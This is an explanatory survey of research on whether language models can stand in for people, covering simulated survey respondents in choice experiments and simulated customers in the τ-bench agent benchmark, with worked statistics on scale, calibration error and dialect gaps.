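Suppose the utility of a subscription falls by 0.1 for every extra dollar a month and rises by 0.6 if the assistant remembers past conversations. A price rise of $6 a month would cancel the benefit of memory, so users are willing to pay up to 0.6 / 0.1 = $6 a month for it.

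Suppose a language model answers the same survey and the coefficients come out as −0.3 and 1.8. Its willingness to pay is also $6, but its scale is three times as high. If the developer charges $10 for the memory, the two logits predict that 40 per cent of people and 23 per cent of simulated users will buy it. At $4, the figures are 55 and 65 per cent. The simulated users would be good enough to estimate what the feature is worth, but a sales forecast would also need the right scale.

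Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, used a well-known experiment in which Americans played immigration officials and chose between pairs of applicants. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, each make 10,000 such choices, and fitted a multinomial logit to each model's choices. The table shows some of the coefficients.

| Applicant | Compared with | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4 divided by people |
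|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished high school | No formal education | 0.60 | 1.70 | 2.8 |
| Has a college degree | No formal education | 0.92 | 2.41 | 2.6 |
| Doctor | Janitor | 0.74 | 2.68 | 3.6 |
| Needed an interpreter | Speaks fluent English | −0.84 | −1.96 | 2.3 |
| Has a contract with a US employer | Will look for work | 0.61 | 4.39 | 7.2 |
| From Iraq | From India | −0.63 | 0.36 | Opposite sign |

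If GPT-4 had the same tastes as people but a higher scale, the last column would show the same number in every row. The numbers for education are nearly the same. Finishing high school is worth 65 per cent as much as a college degree to people and 71 per cent as much to GPT-4. If two applicants differed only in education, people would pick a college graduate over someone with no schooling 72 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 would 92 per cent of the time.

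The other rows show different preferences. In people's choices, a job contract is worth about two thirds as much as a college degree, while in GPT-4's it is worth almost twice as much. GPT-4's choices also slightly favour Iraqi applicants, whereas people's disfavour them. Mao and Zhao conclude that the language models can align with human decision strategies, which seems too strong given these coefficients.

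Some of the apparent difference in scale may also come from the variety of people's tastes. A plain logit fitted to people with conflicting tastes gives smaller coefficients than any of them has individually, because their preferences partly cancel. GPT-4 answered as a single decision-maker, so its coefficients were not reduced in this way.

### Six published experiments, repeated

In a broader comparison from September 2026, *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues repeated six published political science studies with 13 experimental setups, on subjects such as climate agreements, immigration, housing and women in politics. They chose affordable models that answer without lengthy reasoning: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Llama. Each synthetic respondent received the demographic details of one real respondent and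 the same pairs of profiles.

| What they compared | Result |
|---|---|
| How often the chosen profiles had each attribute level | Every model passed in every setup |
| Which complete profiles respondents chose | Every model failed in three studies; results for the others varied |
| Choices of individual respondents | No model passed in any setup with the necessary data |
| Direction of each attribute's effect | Usually the same as for people |
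| Size of each attribute's effect | Often wrong |

The success in the first row means very little, because a language model whose preference is the opposite of people's can pass one of the two tests. That test required a Hellinger distance below 0.3, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If 70 per cent of the candidates that people choose are women and 70 per cent of those that the model chooses are men, the distance is 0.29.

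The other test required a correlation above 0.7 between people's and the model's shares across all attribute levels. In the immigration experiment, each of the two genders has a share near 50 per cent and each of the ten countries has a share near 10 per cent, regardless of preferences. Judging by the logit coefficients for people's choices, random choices would therefore give a correlation well above 0.9.

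For complete profiles, Hung and colleagues measured how many attributes would have to change for the language model's chosen profiles to match people's. They caution that a pass may only mean the data were too sparse to reveal a difference. In the study of women in politics, only the smallest model, Llama 3.2, passed at the standard temperature, yet it was the worst at predicting individual choices. It may have chosen more randomly than the others, which can make a group's choices look more human when people's preferences are weak.

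The comparison of effects is more informative. The researchers estimated average marginal component effects rather than fitting a logit. Each effect is how many percentage points more often people choose a profile when one attribute changes, averaged over all the other attributes in the two profiles. In the climate agreement study, the language models' effects had the right signs and correlated strongly with people's, but their sizes were far off. A difference in scale could produce this pattern, because a respondent who chooses more consistently shows larger effects even with the same tastes. The study doesn't separate differences in scale from differences in taste.

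Across the six studies, the typical error often exceeded 5 percentage points, the size of a typical effect in published conjoint experiments. Effects within subgroups matched less well than overall effects. Switching language models often changed the estimates by more than their sampling error, while changing a model's temperature mattered much less.

All six studies were public before the language models answered, so the models may have learned some of the results in training. Hung and colleagues therefore regard the agreement they found as an upper bound. The bound is reasonable for these five models, but stronger ones could exceed it.

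### GPT-5.4 and the value of a longer life

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of memorised results by collecting people's choices in 2025 and having OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answer the same questions before they published the results. Each question described two complete lives in a few paragraphs and asked which one the respondent would prefer. They randomly varied income, age at death and a few other attributes within 28 basic stories. The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans.

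GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The correlation between GPT-5.4's choice and a person's on the same question was 0.33, or 0.36 when the model reasoned first, compared with 0.22 between two people. But one person's choice is a noisy predictor, and the published correlations imply that the average answer of three or four people would predict a person's choice about as well as GPT-5.4 without reasoning.

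Abdel Haq and colleagues also separated noise from differences in taste by repeating some questions four weeks later. If a person answers at random with probability r and otherwise follows a fixed preference, their two answers have a correlation of (1 − r)². The observed correlation for people was 0.49, which gives r = 0.30. For GPT-5.4 without reasoning, it was 0.83, which gives r = 0.09.

People agreed with themselves more than with one another, so they must also differ in taste. After removing the noise, the researchers estimate that on average 20 per cent of people prefer the life that the majority rejects. They also estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference 86 per cent of the time, or 92 per cent with reasoning, but with standard errors of about 12 percentage points.

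The test of individual choices that models failed in the six political studies required a score above 0.7, roughly equivalent to predicting 70 per cent of choices correctly. In the life survey, a respondent who always knew the majority's true preference would match only 71 per cent of individual choices, and GPT-5.4 matched 66 to 68 per cent. People's preferences in the political studies may have been more or less predictable than in the life survey, but 70 per cent is a demanding standard for a model that knows only someone's demographics.

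The researchers then valued each attribute in terms of income by dividing its coefficient by the coefficient on income. They used a linear regression, in which random answers shrink all the coefficients by the same proportion and so leave the ratios unchanged. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 valued a longer life about 45 per cent more than people did and avoiding hardship at work about 30 per cent less, but neither difference was statistically significant. With reasoning, it valued a longer life about 130 per cent more than people did and avoiding hardship about 75 per cent more, even though reasoning had improved its predictions of individual choices. The version that predicts choices best may not give the best valuations, so a developer should test a simulator on the quantity they need.

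The 28 basic stories are a further check because each combines family, work, hobbies and other circumstances. When GPT-5.4 valued them without reasoning, its valuations explained 84 per cent of the variation in people's valuations and were on the same scale.

This is good evidence that a language model can estimate what people value on average, even when nobody has published the answer. But when the model answered without reasoning, the order of the two stories affected its choices about five times as much as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. Randomising the order, as AlpacaFarm does, keeps this bias from distorting the valuations.

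### Twins of individual respondents

GPT-5.4 did no better when Abdel Haq and colleagues told it the respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, or when they also gave it the respondent's answers to eight questions about attitudes to things like work and risk. It apparently estimated a typical American's preferences without learning how people's tastes differ. Other researchers build digital twins, like those used to test the sign estimator, by giving a language model much more information about one person.

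Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built language-model twins of 500 members of a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 questions withheld from the twins. The best twins scored 78.8 per cent on an accuracy measure that gives partial credit for near misses. For example, answering 6 when the person said 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 counts as 83 per cent accurate.

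High scores are easy to get on this measure. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite an earlier study by Peng and colleagues in which random answers scored 63 per cent, a language model with no information about the person 73 per cent, and a detailed twin 75 per cent. The correlation across people is more revealing because it shows whether the twins of people with high answers also give high answers. It was 0.20 in that study and reached 0.59 with the German twins. However, the two studies used different questions, and a household survey contains many related questions, so some of the held-back answers may have been easy to infer.

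The German twins improved with more information about each person, but with diminishing returns. When the language model had all the available information, it was more accurate with a person's earlier answers word for word than with a written summary.

Neither study of twins fitted a choice model to check whether the spread of taste coefficients was right, and there are reasons to doubt that it was. In the study by Peng and colleagues, twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 measures. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that Brand and colleagues (2023) found GPT's willingness to pay was often inaccurate or had the wrong sign. Training on human conjoint data from the same product category corrected the signs and made the sizes roughly right, but GPT still didn't reproduce differences between demographic groups.

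*Your Reviews Replicate You* (Xuan, Hwang and Lee, 2026) applied twins to conjoint analysis. A language model consulted a person's Reddit posts before choosing between two products for that person. A logistic regression on the twins' choices between computer monitors then estimated the utility of each feature. The twins predicted real users' preferences with 87.7 per cent accuracy. People in the life survey repeated their own choices only 74 per cent of the time, so the preferences in this test were probably more clear-cut than those in a typical conjoint trade-off. People who post often about monitors may also have unusual tastes in them.

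### Correcting synthetic answers with a small human sample

A developer who pools a few human answers with many synthetic ones can get a biased estimate. Suppose a language model says it would buy a product 90 per cent of the time, and a person gives the same answer as the model 80 per cent of the time, whether the model says yes or no. The true share of buyers is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent, but pooling 100 human answers with 1,000 synthetic ones gives an estimate of about 89 per cent. Collecting ten times as many of both would reduce the random error but not the bias.

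Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models for Market Research*, propose a method that learns how the two kinds of answers differ and corrects for it:

1. Ask a small number of people a set of conjoint questions, and have the language model answer the same questions.
2. From these pairs of answers, estimate gⱼ(x, z), the probability that a person chooses alternative j when the question has attributes x and the language model has answered z.
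3. Have the language model answer many more questions.
4. Replace each of these answers with the probabilities from step 2.
5. Fit a logit to the probabilities, as if a fraction of a person had chosen each alternative.

In the example, people agree with the language model 80 per cent of the time, as measured in step 2. Of the model's 1,000 answers, 900 are "buy" and 100 are "don't buy". Step 4 converts these into 900 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.2 = 740 purchases, or 74 per cent, which is the correct share.

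Formally, step 5 chooses the coefficients β that maximise

Σᵢ Σⱼ gⱼ(xᵢ, zᵢ) ln P(j | xᵢ, β)

where i runs over the questions and P is the logit probability. This is ordinary maximum likelihood with probabilities in place of observed choices.

Wang and colleagues prove that the estimator is consistent, meaning that it converges on the right coefficients as both samples grow. The proof requires the questions for people and for the language model to come from the same distribution. The attributes must be bounded and vary enough to separate their effects, and people must have some minimum chance of choosing each product. The function g must also change smoothly with its parameters. Most importantly, the estimate of g must converge on the true relationship between questions, synthetic answers and human answers.

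The method aims to estimate the coefficients of the logit that best approximates people's choices, even if people don't follow a logit. It therefore corrects the language model's errors but keeps the weaknesses of plain logit, such as IIA, and gives no distribution of tastes. Unlimited synthetic data can't make up for a small human sample, because the error in g depends on the number of human answers.

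The synthetic answers can help by usefully summarising the question. If the language model usually picks the better option, a simple g can learn people's preferences from fewer examples than it would need with the attributes alone. As Wang and colleagues point out, the answers contain no extra information about the respondent, because the language model receives only the question and not the respondent's thoughts.

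They tested the method on a 2020 survey in which 1,971 Americans chose between hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines. Each test combined 1,000 synthetic answers with 50 to 200 human ones. The table shows the percentage of human answers the method saved and, in brackets, roughly how many human answers alone would have given the same accuracy.

| Human answers used | With GPT-3.5, June 2023 version | With GPT-4o trained on human answers |
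|---|---|---|
| 50 | 74% (190) | 80% (250) |
| 100 | 46% (190) | 58% (240) |
| 150 | 31% (220) | 50% (300) |
| 200 | −1% (200) | 25% (270) |

The often-quoted savings of 25 to 80 per cent come from the last column. The figures in brackets hardly rise with the number of human answers, so the method was about as accurate as a fixed sample of 200 to 300 answers. With only 50 human answers, it also worked nearly as well with an old language model as with a newer one.

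This suggests that much of the gain comes from smoothing. A plain logit with 11 coefficients fitted to 50 answers gives unstable estimates, and the small neural network that Wang and colleagues used for g probably stabilizes them. A hierarchical Bayesian model fitted only to the human answers would provide some of the same smoothing, and comparing it with their method would show how much the language model contributes.

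Pooling the answers without correction usually made the estimates worse, and using more capable models or step-by-step reasoning often increased the error. The researchers suspect that the language models became "overly rational". A higher scale might partly explain the larger error, because the error measure compares the coefficients rather than their ratios.

A second test, on choices between sports cars, gave savings of 5 to 60 per cent. The vaccine test excluded people who refused both vaccines, because public chatbots tend not to decline vaccination. The test therefore could not show whether the method predicts how many people get vaccinated, which was the main practical question in 2020.

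### Reading probabilities instead of sampling answers

Researchers often ask a language model the same question hundreds of times to estimate how often it picks each option. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2025) proposes a method that needs fewer queries. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every possible token before picking one. The method finds the first token that settles the choice, reads the probabilities of the options at that point, and rescales them to add up to 1.

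For example, after writing "I would choose", GPT-4o might give the next token a 54 per cent chance of naming Pampers, 27 per cent Huggies, 9 per cent neither brand and 10 per cent something else. Dividing the first three probabilities by 0.9 gives 60, 30 and 10 per cent, which Sun and Zhang call the "model belief". An ordinary answer would show only that GPT-4o chose Pampers.

The introductory words vary from run to run and can affect the probabilities, so researchers still need to average several runs. Given the words so far, the rescaled probability of Pampers is the chance that GPT-4o will choose Pampers at that token. Averaging this probability over all possible introductions therefore gives the same result as counting an unlimited number of answers. Averaging probabilities takes fewer runs than counting answers because it removes the randomness of the final pick.

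In one experiment, GPT-4o chose between Pampers, Huggies and neither 1,000 times at each of 16 prices for Pampers. The average variance of a single run was 0.0046 using the model's probabilities and 0.1109 using its choices, so counting choices would take about 24 times as many runs to reach the same precision. The probabilities can also replace the observed choices when fitting a logit model to estimate price sensitivity.

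The method estimates GPT-4o's choices more precisely, but Sun and Zhang used those choices as the true answer and did not test whether they match real customers' choices. If GPT-4o picks Pampers 68 per cent of the time and customers pick them 45 per cent of the time, the method will arrive faster at 68 per cent, which is wrong for customers. It could still make Wang and colleagues' correction method more efficient, since z can be any useful signal, including a probability.

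The method requires access to the token probabilities, which not every provider offers. It also helps less when a language model reasons at length before answering, because the reasoning usually determines the choice before the answer begins.

### Can temperature or personas restore human variety?

First-click tests measure variety directly. A designer shows people a picture of a web page, gives them a task such as finding the opening hours, and records where they click first. The choice set is everything on the page that someone might click.

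Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, repeated 12 such studies from companies and other organisations, with 3,431 participants and 45 tasks. The language model couldn't locate clickable areas accurately by coordinates, so it received a list of them with the picture. In the main version, GPT-4.1 received a description of the whole sample and estimated how many people would click each area.

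GPT-4.1's distribution of clicks differed significantly from people's in 53 per cent of tasks. It identified the most popular area in 71 per cent of tasks, but usually gave that area the overwhelming majority of clicks. Its clicks averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 (all on the same area) to 1 (evenly spread), compared with 0.61 for people's. It also missed areas that many people clicked, such as banners and misleading labels. Designers run click tests to find these mistakes.

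The researchers then varied the temperature, the reasoning and the personas, which described either the whole sample or single people, in specific or generic detail. They also tried the newer GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning. They report that none of these changes brought a noticeable improvement. All three researchers work for UXtweak, which runs a platform for such tests, so they have a commercial interest in human participants. However, their result agrees with the weak effect of temperature in the six political studies.

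However, the experiment compared only two temperatures, the usual setting of 1 and a setting of 0.2, which makes answers less varied. It included nothing above 1. In the main version, temperature also affected only how GPT-4.1 wrote its table of click counts, not how much the simulated people differed from one another.

The logit formula shows why a higher temperature would not be enough. When a language model picks an option with a single token, sampling at temperature T has the same effect as setting the scale to 1/T. Suppose people's clicks split 50, 30 and 20 per cent between a menu, a banner and a search box, while the language model's split 90, 2 and 8 per cent. At a temperature of 4, the model's shares become 52, 20 and 28 per cent. These are about as varied as people's, but the search box is still ahead of the banner, and no temperature will change that order.

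Temperature has a less predictable effect when a model writes several words before choosing, because it also changes those words. In the diaper experiment, Sun and Zhang found that temperatures below 1 exaggerated the more popular brand's share and higher ones evened out the shares, so both can bias the average.

A model can also match how varied people's answers are without matching the answers themselves. In the multiple-choice questions that followed the click tasks, GPT-4.1's answers were about as varied as people's, averaging 0.76 on the same scale compared with 0.72 for people. But the distributions differed significantly on 45 per cent of the questions, and the most popular answer was the same on only half.

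Temperature also can't create lasting differences between simulated users. With a fixed prompt, asking one simulated user twice is the same as asking two of them once each. If the temperature were high enough for simulated users to disagree with one another as much as people do, each would contradict its own earlier answers just as often. In the life survey, people agreed with their own earlier answers much more than with other people's.

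## The τ-bench customer-service test repeated with human customers

A customer who contacts a support desk makes a choice with every message, while a survey respondent makes one choice per question. The customer can give the order number now or wait to be asked, accept a wrong answer or object, and continue or give up. Developers test AI agents on such conversations, usually with a language model playing the customer. Two research teams have repeated one widely used test, τ-bench, with people in that role.

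### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents in a mock online shop with 115 tasks and a mock airline with 50. The agent gets a rulebook and tools, such as functions that look up an order or cancel a booking. A second language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer. It follows written instructions and cannot see what the agent does with its tools.

In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the return of the bottle is the only change to the shop's database and the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Otherwise it receives 0.

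This scoring is objective and uses few resources, but the instructions must allow only one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations and rewrote each instruction until they found no ambiguity. The customer therefore has a fixed preference for every situation the task can produce, as in a random utility model with an infinitely high scale. If she decides to keep the bottle instead, the agent fails the task.

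The simulated customer's wording varies because it is sampled at temperature 1. With GPT-4o as the agent, an average of 61 per cent of the shop tasks were solved, but fewer than 25 per cent were solved in all eight attempts. If every task had the same 61 per cent chance of success, the agent would have solved only 2 per cent of them all eight times, so the tasks must differ greatly in difficulty.

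These repetitions show how an agent handles one customer's rewordings, not how it handles different customers. Some instructions add a mood (the woman with the water bottle is sad and "very brief"), but the task writers invented these moods, and each appears only in its own task. One prompted model plays every customer, and nobody used data from real customers to estimate how many are brief, forgetful or quick to object.

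The simulated customer also makes mistakes. For *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to the test, annotators found customer errors in 40 per cent of the shop conversations and 47 per cent of the airline ones, and the errors prevented the agent from completing the task in 12 and 13 per cent of them, respectively. *AURA* (2025) reports that GPT-4o departed from its instructions in 11 of 50 airline conversations. Yao and colleagues suggest that such mistakes may be realistic, since real customers also differ in skill. This argument holds only if the simulated customers make the same kinds of mistakes as people.

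### People take the customer's place

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, giving 495 conversations. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as customers. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

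The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of the conversations with people. It succeeded more often when most general-purpose language models played the customer, with a rate of up to 77.8 per cent. It succeeded less often with four models trained specially to imitate users or characters, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' difficulty in following complex instructions.

The customers simulated by GPT-4o were more forthcoming and polite than the human ones. One per cent of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29 per cent of people's. Polite expressions appeared in 49 per cent of GPT-4o's messages and 15 per cent of people's. When returning an air purifier, one participant typed just a name and postcode, later admitted they didn't know which order it was, and needed eight messages. GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three messages.

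They also seldom pushed back. In another task, the agent found the wrong booking. The participant replied "Wrong reservation" twice, whereas GPT-4o apologised, asked for help, and told the agent to add three bags to the booking anyway. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the differences, so they don't show how often such things happen.

The participants rated the agent after each conversation, and the language models rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1 gave higher ratings than people did, by 18 per cent of the scale for overall performance and 55 per cent for how human the agent seemed. But it was slightly less likely than people to mark the task as completed.

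The benchmark's own reward matched customers' opinions no better. Customers said the task had succeeded in 70.6 per cent of the conversations with a reward of 0, and called 33 per cent of those with a reward of 1 failures or only partial successes. Some of this disagreement is to be expected, because an agent that correctly refuses a refund earns the reward even though the customer gets no money back, and a customer can't see whether the agent changed the wrong record.

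### The User-Sim Index

To summarise these comparisons, Zhou and colleagues created the User-Sim Index (USI), which is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them compare behaviour. For each measured behaviour, the score is

100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the model's rate and H is people's. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of messages and people in 15.3 per cent, so its politeness score is 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or 48 out of 100. The fifth score measures how closely the agent's success rates match those with people, and the sixth compares ratings of the agent. The table shows the results for the simulator with the highest index, DeepSeek-V3.1, and for one near the bottom. The column for people shows how well the three groups matched one another.

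| Score | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style, such as length and politeness | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Amount and timing of information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Doubts, questions and objections | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reactions associated with errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
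| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks 28th of 31 on the index, yet it reproduced the agent's success rates as well as another group of people did. The index could therefore mislead a developer who wants to know how often an agent will succeed, because most of it concerns how the customer writes.

The index also can't detect lasting differences between people because, like the realism score for travel diaries, it compares average behaviour. A developer would need data on how behaviour varies between people to know how many customers an agent will infuriate.

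The gap between 76.0 and 92.7 may also be somewhat exaggerated. A score of 97.4 for people's ratings would require strangers in different conversations to give almost identical marks. The researchers may have compared group averages for people but individual tasks for the models.

More capable language models did not reliably simulate customers better. Within OpenAI's series, the index rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 61.7. Zhou and colleagues also told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but it expressed doubt twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

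### Measuring the error in success rates

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at success rates and at who the customers were. The team, from the AI company Cohere and the University of California, Irvine, used GPT-4o as the agent and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

The first experiment varied the simulated customer on all 115 shop tasks. The agent's success rate was 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8 with GPT-4o, 71.3 with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the simulated customer can therefore shift an agent's score by up to 9 points, about as much as developers might hope to gain from a new version of the agent. The estimate is rough because it comes from three runs per model.

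To select tasks for the comparison with people, the researchers ran every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0 to 100 per cent. Each participant completed four of these 18 tasks.

Both teams measured the mismatch in success rates with a calibration error:

Σ w_b · |s_b − h_b|

Here s_b is the agent's success rate with simulated customers on tasks of difficulty b, h_b is its success rate with people, and w_b is the share of conversations or tasks at that difficulty. In this invented example, all figures are percentages except the gaps, which are in percentage points:

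| Difficulty | Share | Success, simulated | Success, people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40 | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Medium | 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Easy | 20 | 100 | 90 | 10 |

The calibration error is 0.4 × 15 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 16 points. The average success rates differ by only 4 points (52 per cent with simulated customers and 48 per cent with people) because the simulation underestimates success on hard tasks and overestimates it on the others, so the errors partly cancel.

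Seshadri and colleagues found the same pattern. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time, and the calibration error was 15.1. The agent succeeded with 30.8 per cent of people on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and with 39.0 per cent on tasks it had completed in three of the five.

Part of this error would appear even with a perfect simulator. A task may fail all five runs by bad luck, and new conversations will then go better, whoever plays the customer. If the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, tasks with no successes in five runs have an average true rate of 14 per cent, and tasks with three successes have an average of 57 per cent. A simulator compared with new runs of itself would then have a calibration error of about 8.6 points, more than half of the 15.1. Zhou and colleagues mostly avoided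 this problem by setting each task's difficulty from its average success across all 31 simulators.

Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that measured difficulty is sensitive to prompting, because 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level when they told GPT-4o to be less polite and repeated the five runs. But under the same assumption, about 11 tasks would have moved if they had repeated the runs with the original prompt.

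### Dialect, age and country

The agent's success rate and the quality of the simulation both depended on who the customer was.

| Participants | Success rate, % | Calibration error, points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| Aged 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| Aged 35–54 | 52.2 | 11.3 |
| Aged 55 and over | 52.1 | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
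| Aged 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| Aged 35–54 | 39.9 | 21.6 |
| Aged 55 and over | 33.4 | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The calibration error for speakers of Standard American English is not much larger than a perfect simulator would have produced. It is far larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a developer relying on the simulation would overestimate how well the agent serves them.

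The dialect gap remains after accounting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. In a logistic model, the estimated odds of success were 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English as for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), based on a coefficient of 0.61. Among those aged 55 and over, the odds were 3.5 times as high, although that group included only 22 AAVE speakers.

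The study can't fully separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups, because all the speakers of Standard American English were White and all the speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black. A test that changes only the wording gives better evidence that language affects agents' performance. *Lost in the Request* (2026) did this for agents that handle email and other office tasks, using the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Rewriting requests in varieties such as Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English lowered average scores on all three benchmarks, and indirect phrasing lowered them by 3 to 22 points.

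Differences between countries were not statistically significant. Each country had about 40 people and fewer than 30 conversations per difficulty level, so chance alone would produce an average gap of about 7 points at each level.

Seshadri and colleagues also tried giving the simulated customer a typical name and a home city. This reduced the calibration error by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 for Kenya. The tasks' difficulty levels shift from one set of runs to the next, so neither change is good evidence about this kind of prompting.

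### Does simulation flatter agents?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode" for agents. Seshadri and colleagues found a smaller and less uniform effect. On the 18 tasks, the success rate was 50.0 per cent with simulated customers and 45.2 per cent with people in the United States. The rate with speakers of Standard American English was almost the same as with simulated customers.

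The selection of tasks explains some of the difference. Picking three tasks at each success rate fixed the simulated average at 50 per cent. The full set of 115 shop tasks has more easy ones, on which the simulation overestimated success for most of the groups, so a comparison on the full set would probably have shown a larger overestimate.

The participants in the two studies also seem to have behaved differently. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones, and blamed the customer alone for 62 per cent of the failures in the first group and 40 per cent in the second. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, used a language model to help analyse 483 of the Carnegie Mellon conversations and blamed the customer for 21 per cent of the failures. Different definitions of blame may explain part of the gap. But Zhou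 and colleagues also used GPT-5 to check every human conversation and kept only those in which the participant followed the instructions well enough, which probably removed many of the kinds of mistakes that remained in Seshadri and colleagues' data.

A company forecasting how many requests its agent will resolve has to count failures caused by careless customers, but someone studying the agent's own skill may want to exclude them. When Kantharuban and Mueller excluded failures caused by the customer or the test environment, the agent's success rate with human customers rose from 61 to 75 per cent. With GPT-5.4 mini as the customer, it rose from 70 to 81 per cent, so the gap shrank from 9 points to 6.

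The human results are harder to interpret because the participants were role-playing. They lose nothing if they forget to exchange the office chair, so they have less reason to remember than a real customer who would have to keep the wrong one. Real customers also know what they bought without reading it in a side panel. Some of the human errors in these studies would therefore be rarer in real life. Real customers may also be much angrier when an agent makes a mistake, so some real reactions are probably missing from the results.

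An agent that does nothing passes 38 per cent of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6 per cent of its shop tasks, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), because the correct outcome of those tasks leaves the database unchanged. The customer's behaviour matters less in such tasks, so they may hide differences between human and simulated customers.

Neither team tested more than one agent with human customers, so their results show that success rates from simulation can be wrong, but not that simulation ranks agents in the wrong order. If a simulated customer raised every agent's score by 10 points, the scores could still be used to identify the best agent. Similarly, AlpacaFarm ranked training methods correctly but got their win rates wrong.

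### Newer simulated customers

The models in both studies are now old, and most newer work reuses the Carnegie Mellon conversations. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, tested GPT-5.5 as the agent. It succeeded 82.4 to 84.4 per cent of the time when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer. They compare this with 63.6 per cent for people, which would mean that simulated customers now overstate an agent's success by even more than before. But 63.6 per cent is exactly the earlier result for GPT-5.2. If they reused it, some of the gap of about 20 points comes from GPT-5.5 being a better agent.

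Kantharuban and Mueller kept GPT-5.2 as the agent, which makes their comparison cleaner. The agent succeeded 61 per cent of the time with human customers. With simulated customers given the standard instructions, it succeeded 70 per cent of the time when GPT-5.4 mini played the customer and 40 per cent when Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did. Simulated customers can therefore make the test too easy or too hard, although both of these models are small and cheap.

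Making the simulated customer seem more human did not reliably fix this. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a program that writes personas and improves them until the resulting conversations resemble the Carnegie Mellon ones. In a blinded test, judges thought these simulated customers were human 80 per cent of the time, the same rate as for real people. The distribution of measured behaviours overlapped with people's by 79 per cent, up from 56 per cent with the standard instructions. This is a better comparison than the User-Sim Index because it covers the spread of behaviour as well as the average. But when Kantharuban and Mueller used the method with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the agent's success rate fell to 27 per cent, even further from the 61 per cent with human customers.

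Their own method uses records of conversations to learn how to describe different customers, then gives these descriptions to a language model. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, it gave a success rate of 73 per cent, which was 12 points too high, whereas the standard instructions gave a rate 21 points too low. With GPT-5.4 mini, it was about as far off as the standard instructions. Both they and *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) recommend checking success rates separately from how human the simulated customers seem.

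Training a model to simulate people can also improve particular behaviours. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that a model much smaller than the leading ones scored 93.2 for reactions associated with errors, almost the same as the 93.5 for people.

Many benchmarks still use a single prompted model as the customer. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, measured how often each candidate model departed from its instructions and then chose GLM-5.2 for the role. Selecting a customer this way makes the scores more reliable, because the customer causes fewer failures. It may also make the customer less realistic, since people depart from their instructions too.

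### Which behaviours could a choice model describe?

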